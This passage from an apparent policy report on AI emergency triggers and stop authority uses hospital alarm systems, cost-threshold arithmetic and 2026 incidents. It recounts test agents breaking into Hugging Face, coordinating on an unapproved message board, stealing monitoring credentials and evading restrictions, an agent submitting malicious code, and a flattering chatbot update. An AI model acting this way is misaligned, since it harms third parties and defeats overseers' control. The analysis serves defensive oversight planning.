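- **Confidence.** In a study of missed calls, 52% of the staff at the bedside thought they had the situation under control.

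Fear seems to matter less than the other two, although people may be reluctant to admit to it. Confidence is the hardest to deal with, because someone who thinks the ward is coping sees no reason to ask for help. Doctors delay too, and one study in Difonzo's review found that they called late for 29% of patients, compared with 18% for nurses.

Late calls can become less common over time. Five years after one rapid response system began, 22% of calls were late, compared with 40% in an earlier group of patients.

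### Martha's Rule

When staff are wrongly confident, someone else has to be able to raise the alarm. Martha Mills, 13, died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021 after staff failed to act on her parents' concerns. Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service (NHS) began introducing in 2024, lets patients, families and staff request an urgent review from a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* (2026) describes a contract that requires every NHS trust to have the scheme in place by 31 March 2027.

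NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) has the most detailed figures, for September 2024 to March 2026:

| Caller | Calls | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. The rest ended with advice. Many of the calls that weren't about acute deterioration concerned real problems, such as a late medicine or a delayed test.

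By June, the government had counted more than 2,100 Martha's Rule calls that required changes in treatment and more than 600 that led to urgent transfers (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). By the end of July, the scheme had received more than 19,000 calls, including a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

Callers also identified patients whom the warning scores had missed. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration, and 81% of those scores were too low to trigger a review. More than two-thirds of the low-scoring cases still led to a transfer or another change in treatment. The woman in the example had a score of 3 at 2 p.m., so she would have been a low-scoring case if her daughter had called then to say her mother didn't seem herself.

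Nobody knows how many of these patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare ways of detecting deterioration, and a three-year national evaluation only began in July, so it is too early to say how many lives the scheme saves. But it takes few resources to run. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven trusts received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

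### Who could force a second look at an AI system?

Under Martha's Rule, callers can require someone from another team to come and look at the patient, but they can't order a scan or overrule the consultant. Almost anyone can report a problem to an AI company through a complaint form or feedback button, but the company rarely has to look into it that day.

Under a rule like Martha's Rule, two uneasy expert testers at OpenAI could have required someone outside the launch team to spend a day talking to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release. The reviewer would have had no measure of flattery either, but might have noticed it after a few hours of conversation.

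At the heater retailer, the support worker who spots the dangerous advice at eight tells the duty manager. The manager may reply that customers are delighted with the service, which is true. The worker then needs someone else to call, perhaps whoever handles product safety. That person should be able to switch off the replacement tool immediately, just as a hospital's emergency team can start treatment. If that person can only write to the duty manager, the decision goes back to the manager the worker first told.

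The retailer may also find a fault in the developer's model. Its staff see thousands of real conversations that the developer may never read, so they are in roughly the position of ward nurses. A developer could give every business customer a phone number that someone answers at night, and promise that an engineer will look at serious reports within an hour.

Giving this right to every user would be much harder. In March 2026 English hospitals received about one Martha's Rule call for every 1,270 admissions. If the same share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had asked for reviews in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to handle nearly 400,000 requests a week. It could instead promise a prompt human review when several unconnected users report the same new behaviour within a few hours. A single report should be enough if it says a model is encouraging someone to kill himself.

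Outside researchers currently rely heavily on personal contacts to raise an alarm. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury secretary within a day, but a graduate student with the same jailbreak would probably have filled in a web form. The student might also have broken the developer's terms of service by testing the safeguards, and could lose their account for reporting the jailbreak. Developers could promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and privately report what they find.

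European law gives outsiders a little more opportunity to raise the alarm. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the EU AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A panel of independent scientists can also send the European Commission a formal alert about a general-purpose model, and the Commission may then investigate. Neither route guarantees a quick response.

Sometimes whoever raises the alarm doesn't know which company to call, as happened to Hugging Face during the July break-in. A shared emergency line between AI developers and hosting companies would have let Hugging Face ask all of them at once whether the intruding agents were theirs.

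### Protection for a mistaken alarm

Whistleblower laws protect some of these people from retaliation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if they turn out to be wrong.

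Under the law, "catastrophic" risks are those such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester's concern that a chatbot was too flattering would be unlikely to qualify, and the retailer's support worker doesn't work for a frontier developer. Another California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but many anomalies break no law.

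The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, even if they report something inaccurate by honest mistake. It generally doesn't cover users who have no working relationship with the company.

Both laws are designed for investigating misconduct, which takes time. California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Under the EU directive, an organisation has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and up to three months after that to give feedback. Those timelines are reasonable for an accusation of fraud, but too slow to help someone who thinks a chatbot is telling customers to plug in a dangerous heater.

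The law also does little about the reasons that hospital staff give for staying silent, such as consultants who sound annoyed when telephoned or a mistaken belief that everything was under control. A company has to deal with these problems itself. It could let staff call the reviewer without telling their manager first, and keep mistaken calls out of performance reviews unless the caller knowingly made a false report.

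The hospital researchers identified patients who had met the criteria for a call and checked whether anyone had called. They learned more this way than they would have by counting calls, since an alarm line can be quiet because nothing is wrong or because nobody dares to use it. To check whether its own alarm line is working, an AI company could similarly ask after each anomaly who noticed it first and how long they waited before telling someone.

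## How should trigger conditions be set?

People who respond to an alarm about an AI system rarely know at first whether the danger is real. Waiting for proof can mean acting too late, but stopping the system at every alarm would make it useless. The people who write a trigger therefore have to decide how much evidence justifies an emergency measure, weighing the harm it could prevent against the disruption it would cause.

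### Comparing the cost with the harm

Call the probability that the danger is real p, the cost of the emergency measure C, and the harm it would avert H. Acting costs C whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs H if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages out at p × H. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × H is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by H, when:

p > C/H

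Suppose a halt costs $1 million and would avert $50 million of damage. The halt is worth ordering if the probability of that damage is above 2%. A manager who waits until the damage seems more likely than not is using a threshold 25 times too high.

H covers only the harm that the measure can still prevent. Switching off the heater retailer's replacement tool at six would have kept any further dangerous heaters from going out, but by midnight many would already have been in the post. The same evidence can therefore justify a stop early in an emergency but not later. C includes the harm to people who lose the service, such as a customer with a smoking heater who has to wait in a phone queue.

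The person deciding whether to intervene often bears the consequences of only one kind of mistake. A developer that pauses a test loses its own time and money, while much of the harm from a test that gets out of control falls on strangers. An official who orders a model offline loses almost nothing from the outage but would take the blame for a disaster. The developer will therefore tend to demand too much evidence and the official too little, which is a good reason to agree on the figures in advance.

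For a permissive override, C is the damage an untested change might do, which people in a hurry tend to underestimate. The danger that prompts the override may already be certain. For example, the manufacturer had announced the heater recall, so the retailer only had to judge how likely the new text was to make things worse.

The rule gives absurd answers if H has no upper limit. If H is human extinction, C/H is close to zero, and any rumour would justify cutting the power to a city. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The paper uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does. A 5% chance of that is enough to justify planning and research, but an order to shut down a particular system needs evidence about that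 system, preferably evidence that a second person can check.

### One alarm or two

Suppose a company's AI agent has a real emergency in 1 of every 10,000 hours. A detector checks the agent every hour, catching 95% of emergencies and giving a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. When the alarm goes off, the chance of a real emergency is about 0.9%, not the 95% many people would guess, because normal hours are so much more common than emergencies.

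The company then adds a second detector that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Over a million hours, the figures would look like this:

| | Emergency hours | Normal hours | Chance of a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| First detector sounds | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Both detectors sound | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Suppose an emergency would do $100 million of harm. Disabling one of the agent's tools costs $0.5 million in lost business, so C/H is 0.5% and one alarm is enough to justify it. Halting the whole agent costs $2 million, so C/H is 2% and one alarm is not enough, but two easily are.

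That comparison assumes that either measure alone would avert the full $100 million, but if disabling the tool did that, the halt would be unnecessary. If disabling the tool averts only $60 million, its C/H rises to 0.83%, and the probability after one alarm is still just above that. The halt then costs an extra $1.5 million and averts the other $40 million, so it is justified only if the probability is at least 3.75%, which the probability after two alarms still exceeds.

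### Graded triggers

The example leads to graded triggers, where weak evidence allows cheap measures and stronger evidence allows more disruptive ones. Using the original $100 million for every measure, the company's list might look like this:

| Measure | Cost | Probability needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake an engineer | $1,000 | 0.001% | One alarm |
| Disable the tool | $0.5 million | 0.5% | One alarm |
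| Halt the agent | $2 million | 2% | Two independent alarms |
| Close every service that uses the same model | $60 million | 60% | Two independent alarms and an engineer's confirmation |

A first measure that causes little disruption also gives the engineer time to look for better evidence. Once the tool is off, the engineer can spend half an hour reading the agent's records while the agent does less damage.

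The drawback is frequent small disruptions. If the agent runs around the clock, the first detector will give about 88 false alarms a year, and disabling the tool each time will cost a total of $44 million a year. The expected benefit justifies that cost, since the agent has nearly one real emergency a year, but few managers would put up with losing a tool more than once a week, and the staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. The company would do better to spend some of that money on improving the detector. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of normal hours would raise the chance that a single alarm is real to almost 9%, which is enough to justify a full halt.

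Nobody has reliable figures like these for real AI agents, because serious emergencies are rare and the agents keep changing. But people can still use rough figures to settle an argument. If everyone agrees that a halt would cost about $2 million and would prevent at least $100 million in losses if the danger is real, they only have to decide whether the danger is more than 2% likely, not whether anyone has proved it.

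### When two alarms are really one

Two alarms are much better than one only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Detectors that read the same records may both go off when the records are corrupted. Suppose half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second. Over a million hours, both would sound in about 5,000 normal hours and 90 emergencies, so the chance of a real emergency when both sounded would be 1.8%. That is too low to justify the halt, but a company that assumed independence would believe the chance was 47%.

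Detectors can also all fail to go off, which is worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July obtained credentials for the sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If an agent can interfere with several detectors at once, a lack of alarms is no longer reassuring. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that companies should expect models to attack those controls.

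The second alarm should therefore come from a different kind of source. The retailer could compare the agent's records with the courier's count of parcels, which the agent can't edit. A support worker could also read a sample of chats, since a person is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a program that counts complaints.

### Fixed thresholds and broad standards

A trigger can be a number, like the 7% fall that halts US stock trading, or a standard, like "imminent serious harm".

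Numerical triggers are faster to apply than standards because a computer can check them immediately, and nobody has to defend a personal judgement later. A person has to interpret a standard, perhaps in the middle of the night and while a colleague explains how much a shutdown would cost.

Numerical limits are also easier to game than standards. Staff who want to avoid declaring an emergency can record one large loss as two smaller ones, and an agent may learn to stay just below a limit. A standard such as "imminent harm" is harder to game this way, but someone who doesn't want to act can nearly always argue that the harm isn't imminent yet. This is a particular problem with AI agents, because an agent that collects passwords may do no damage for days and then do a great deal in minutes. Staff who wait until harm is imminent could have very little time left to act.

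Standards work better than thresholds for unforeseen cases, because nobody can set a threshold for a problem they haven't thought of measuring. The best arrangement combines the two, as hospitals do when they let a nurse call for help even if a patient's warning score is low. Thresholds can trigger the less disruptive measures automatically, while a standard lets a person go further or act when the numbers look normal.

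A trigger works better if it depends on what the system has done rather than on a prediction of what will happen. OpenAI is drafting such triggers for signs of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and breaches of another company's security. An engineer can check whether any of these has happened without forecasting the harm.

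OpenAI also combines a fixed time limit with human judgement. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the alert.

The most useful part of this rule is that doubt leads to a pause. OpenAI has in effect decided that C is so small compared with H that even a remaining suspicion justifies pausing. This makes sense for an internal test, where a mistaken pause wastes some computing time, but less sense for a model that hospitals depend on, where C is far larger.

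### What counts as an incident in law

Laws that only require companies to report AI incidents still matter for emergency triggers, because companies need a way to detect incidents before they can report them.

California's frontier AI law uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
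- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The first three categories all require actual harm. A California State Assembly analysis lists this narrowing of some categories among the changes to the bill. The narrowing saves companies from reporting every minor failure, but it also leaves out many near misses, which are often the best warning available.

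The deadlines differ more than the subject matter. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and allows only 72 hours. The EU AI Act sets deadlines for high-risk systems, and a voluntary EU code of practice sets others for the most capable general-purpose models.

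| Rules | What starts the clock | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Determining that an incident occurred, or knowing enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
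| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

New York's wording is the best. In the text the State Senate publishes, the 72-hour reporting period can begin when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay its report by putting off an official conclusion.

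None of these deadlines would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It injured nobody, so the first three parts of California's definition would not apply, and lawyers could argue about the fourth. The deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the break-in. If the incident had counted, OpenAI would have had 15 days from that discovery on 20 July, until 4 August, to report it. It disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Fast reports can help other companies protect themselves, but a stop needs a separate, much earlier trigger.

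### Proposed scales

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It called for governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Several researchers have since proposed ways to sort incidents.

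Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It places each scenario by severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. The result is three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but not enough to count as a national-level event by the economic threshold that US agencies use.
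- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control ends in human extinction.

These degrees of severity help lawmakers specify whether they mean a misbehaving chatbot or human extinction. They are much less useful to an engineer on duty, because nobody knows how severe an incident is until it is over. Judged by the harm it did, the Hugging Face break-in would probably be a Deviation, the mildest degree. An engineer who had classified it that way on the first day might not have treated it as urgent.

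Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, start from warning signs instead of outcomes, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has seen any of these indicators, to 5, when control has fundamentally failed. At Level 1, the indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.

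An ambiguous trigger could cause a long argument during an emergency. In August, for example, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated that summer's incidents at Level 2. But the description of Level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment, and IST found three indicators in one of the incidents. If an incident has to meet every condition for Level 4, including widespread incidents in real use, Level 2 is a fair rating. If one or two conditions are enough, that incident might belong at Level 4.

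The levels also describe the state of the world more than the state of one system. A government could use them to decide when to hold more exercises or hire more inspectors, but a developer can't use them to decide whether to stop a test in progress.

### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses more on the response. He separates accidental loss of control, such as trading agents that interact too quickly for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines the people in charge of it. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers that are installed in advance and quick to reset. Adversarial loss of control calls for deliberate, authorised steps that escalate and stay in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

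The responses are split because an accident ends when someone breaks the connection that keeps it going, whereas an adversary adapts. It might leave dormant copies on other computers and start again once the restrictions are lifted. Gruetzemacher divides both kinds of response into three classes of severity. For an adversary, the mildest class is closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the next is shutting down networks and computing centres, and the most severe is cutting power and industrial production.

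This distinction is sensible, but Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification. Staff would need both to choose a response, because an adversarial system might look just like a faulty one in its first hours.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident don't fit neatly into either category. They were trying to do well in a test, and there is no sign that they wanted power over anyone. Yet when OpenAI closed some of their routes in early July, they were back on the internet within days. It is better to ask whether a system adapts to a restriction than whether it is hostile, because engineers can observe adaptation. If the behaviour stops after the first restriction and doesn't resume, staff can treat it as an accident. If the system finds a way around the restriction, they should move to the next step and keep the restrictions in place until they understand what happened.

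### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Two incidents show how much a trigger depends on somebody noticing the signal and passing it on. One was the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, and the other took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In both, agents were taking tests of their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards off.

| Date | Signal | Who noticed | What they did |
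|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unapproved message board, and forbidden internet access | A team inside OpenAI | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network | OpenAI's security tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A crashed service, with signs of a serious compromise | OpenAI's monitoring | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
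| Week of 13 July | Several related signs of an intrusion | Hugging Face | Removed the intruder and announced the incident on 16 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security tool | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 28 July | Traffic leaving through an anonymity network | AISI's security team | Staff ended all the runs within an hour |

OpenAI's stop came more than seven weeks after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert. The staff had a reasonable argument for the June decision, though it is easy to criticise now. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things, so an alert about scanning is weaker evidence of a problem there than on an ordinary office network.

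But in addition to the alert, the staff had their investigation's finding that the agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. Suppose, for illustration, that a day's pause would have cost $100,000 and a break-in at another company would do $10 million of damage. A 1% chance of a break-in would then have justified the pause, and given the evidence, the chance was very likely at least that high. The unauthorised coordination would also have met one of the triggers that OpenAI is now drafting.

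The June alert was also a second alarm, because a team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access a month earlier. The team's observation was fairly independent of an automatic security tool. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not recognise that the message board existed or that it was important. Two alarms can justify a stronger measure only if the same person receives both, so a company with graded triggers needs to collect every warning in one place, including those that nobody acted on.

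It isn't clear who had the final say over stopping the test in June. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who approves restarting it, which suggests the old rules left some doubt. In early July the security staff fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed within two days. That was too soon, because the company didn't yet understand what the agents were doing. Requiring, for example, a written explanation of the message board before restarting might have prevented the attack.

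Even a firm decision to stop took time to carry out. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the incident is not a fair test of how the monitor would handle something new.

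Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, without access to the agents' reasoning. It used AI models to sort through its security data and found the break-in by connecting several signals. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

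AISI responded much faster once it had an alert. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the team running the test was reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Staff declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and isolated the machines. One alarm was enough to act on because traffic through an anonymity network has few innocent explanations and ending a test does little harm. The people who understood the test could also stop it themselves.

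Detection was the weak point. The harmful activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI later found it in 10 of 122 runs. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring for these tests. Meanwhile, a volunteer who maintained the software project had recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it, but was unlikely to know to contact a British government office.

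AISI had judged the risk of giving agents open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In terms of the basic rule, H had grown while the trigger stayed the same. A more capable model can do more damage before anyone stops it, so a lower probability should be enough to justify a stop. Whoever sets the triggers should recalculate them before each new model's first test.

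## Who should hold the power to stop, and who the power to permit?

Once a company has set its triggers, it has to decide who may act on them and how many of those people must agree. If any one of five senior engineers can act alone, the company will rarely miss a real emergency but will often intervene needlessly. Requiring three of them to agree will reduce needless interventions, but the company will miss more emergencies.

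### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for hunting, as many other people could have done. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate how, when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value decides for all of them.

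This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless. In the paper's model, everyone wants the best overall result, but each person estimates the step's value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. If five people can each go ahead, at least one would do so about 58% of the time.

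The curse also applies to vetoes. When any one person can block a step, the most pessimistic person decides whether it happens, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Likewise, if any engineer can order an emergency stop, the most alarmed engineer decides whether the system keeps running.

Suppose an AI company gives emergency authority to five people who judge independently. Each mistakes a false alarm for a real danger 5% of the time and recognises a real danger 60% of the time. The chance that all five judge a false alarm correctly is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that at least one acts by mistake.

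| Number who must agree | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of acting on a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 99% |
| Two | 2.3% | 91% |
| Three | 0.1% | 68% |
| All five | Almost zero | 8% |

The best number depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose 1 alarm in 100 is real, and missing a real danger costs $10 million more than a stop would have. Over 1,000 alarms, mistaken stops and missed dangers would together cost:

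| Cost of one mistaken stop | Any one may stop | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $3.3 million | $8.9 million | $31.8 million |
| $100,000 | $23.4 million | $10.9 million | $31.9 million |
| $5 million | $1,121 million | $120.5 million | $37.5 million |

Anyone should be able to pause an internal test for an hour, because a mistaken pause would do very little harm. A stop that costs $5 million should need three people to agree.

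Permissions should usually require several approvals, as the most disruptive stops do. If any one of the five could lift a safeguard alone, nearly a quarter of bad requests would succeed. Requiring three approvals would stop almost all of those, but also about a third of good requests. That is normally acceptable, since a refusal only causes a delay, while nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. Two approvals would have been enough for the heater retailer's corrected text, an unusual case in which waiting was dangerous and the retailer could easily withdraw the text.

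Whoever restarts a system after an emergency stop is also permitting it to run. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even when people can undo each other's actions, they may end up in a wasteful tug-of-war. If one engineer can stop an agent and another can restart it alone, they could keep reversing each other's decisions. A company can avoid this by letting one person stop the agent but requiring two to restart it.

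### When a stop is the dangerous choice

The argument so far applies only to stops that do little harm and can be reversed. If a hospital uses an AI system to order medicines or a grid operator uses one to balance supply, switching it off at the wrong moment can kill people, and switching it back on won't undo that. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, warn that a simultaneous failure across the major AI providers could bring down systems that depend on them, from banking to healthcare to food distribution. An order to shut down all those providers at once could have the same effect.

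The number of approvals for either a stop or a permission should therefore depend on how bad a mistake would be and how easily someone could undo it. One person could still disable a single function of a hospital's agent, but turning off the whole agent should take at least two people, including someone who knows whether the hospital can manage without it.

The figures above also rest on two assumptions that may not hold in real companies. Three approvals, like three alarms, are no better than one if they all depend on the same dashboard. And the 99% chance of catching a real danger assumes that everyone looks at the problem and acts. If each person leaves it to the others half the time, the chance that anyone acts falls to 83%. The riders who walked past the trapped man near Boston could all have pressed the stop button. It is better to have one named person on duty who must decide, with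 others free to act as well.

Some writers think the curse is overrated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their remedy, a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. Sometimes only the dissenters are right, as were the few testers who felt uneasy about the flattering ChatGPT update. This is a good reason to let individuals raise alarms and order stops that do little harm, but a weak reason to let them lift safeguards alone.

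*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes that the unilateralist's curse affects every group regardless of how its members reason. Bostrom and colleagues agree that people who know about the problem can correct for it. Each person should consider what it would imply about the action's value if nobody else wanted to act, and require a higher estimate of that value before acting. In one version of their model, a sole decision-maker should act whenever the estimate is above zero, but each of four people should act only if it is above 1. Few engineers will do this calculation during an emergency, so it makes more sense to build the caution into the number of approvals required.

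### Five candidates

Emergency authority could be held by a company's engineers, or by people working for its customers, independent institutes, governments or courts. A good holder would understand the danger, act quickly, have no stake in the decision, have a recognised right to make it, and have access to the system, but none of these groups does well on all five criteria.

| Holder | Knowledge | Speed | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy | Reach |
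|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on the model, weak on its uses | Minutes | Loses revenue in a stop | Answers mainly to its owners | Models on its own servers |
| Deployer | Best on the use, weak on the model | Minutes | Loses business in a stop | Strong over its own operations | Its own systems |
| Safety institute | Good if it has inside access | Hours | Small, unless its own test went wrong | Depends on its legal mandate | None without new powers |
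| Government agency | Mostly borrowed from others | Hours to days | Political | Strong if a law is clear | Companies within its jurisdiction |
| Court | What the parties present | Hours at best | Smallest | Strong | Whoever the order names |

### Developers

CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, thinks developers should be responsible for ensuring safety and that fears about AI are "becoming a panic". Developers have a practical advantage because they may see a dangerous ability before anyone else knows it exists, and can withdraw a model from thousands of customers at once.

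Developers sometimes hold back. Dario Amodei revealed in November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. He called this a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is evidence of restraint, but Anthropic planned it in advance, with no security incident under way and no customers losing a service. It is therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a sudden incident involving a profitable model already in use.

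The people at a developer who have the knowledge may also lack the authority. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Both companies leave the biggest decisions to their chief executives. The argument that the developer knows best therefore supports giving authority to its engineers more than to its management, at least for short stops.

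The conflict of interest is hard to remove. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei agrees big technology companies should not regulate themselves. A developer should be free to stop its own model without outside approval, unless people's lives depend on the service. But it is much less suited to be the only judge of whether to skip a safety test.

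### Deployers

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) makes the fullest case for the customer. Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, argues that whoever authorises an AI system's action and answers for the consequences should have the final say over it. A developer sees its model issue a command, but the customer knows whether the command changes a test page or a whole country's payment system.

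One of Wang's examples is a permissive override, in which someone asks an agent during an incident to give a contractor temporary access to a restricted system. The developer can recommend caution, but it doesn't know who in the organisation may grant the exception, whether the contractor is subject to special rules, or when the access should end. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

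Wang compares developers and deployers on six criteria and finds that deployers do better on five, including knowledge of the context and exposure to the consequences. Developers do better only at seeing dangerous new abilities early, but that criterion could matter more than the other five when a model can break into hospitals. Wang concedes much of this and accepts that developers may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic deployments, while deployers keep authority over ordinary business actions.

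The argument about consequences is also incomplete. A deployer answers for harm to its own business and customers, but an agent can harm people unconnected to either. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract that would have let it stop OpenAI's agents when they broke in. Deployers should have the final say where they would bear most of the harm, as they would in many everyday decisions but few of the worst emergencies.

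### Safety institutes

An independent body could judge a danger without losing money if it ordered a stop. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to turn AI safety institutes, which now mostly test models and give advice, into public authorities with formal roles in a crisis. Governments would fund them for this work and set out in advance which conditions trigger emergency powers and how those powers remain democratically accountable.

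Their reasoning draws on the 2008 financial crash, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic. They conclude that governments respond better to crises when the institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. A purely advisory institute would have to negotiate its authority during the emergency. In June, for example, officials could take Fable 5 offline without asking the US government's testing centre.

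An institute would still need to know what is happening inside the companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work within AI developers with the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could learn of an anomaly within minutes and would be well placed to declare an emergency. They might also grow close to the colleagues they are supposed to judge, so a company should not be able to choose or dismiss them on its own.

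Institutes can have conflicts of interest too. An institute's own tests can go wrong, as the UK AI Security Institute's did in July, so it shouldn't be the only body able to halt them.

### Government agencies and the charge of regulatory capture

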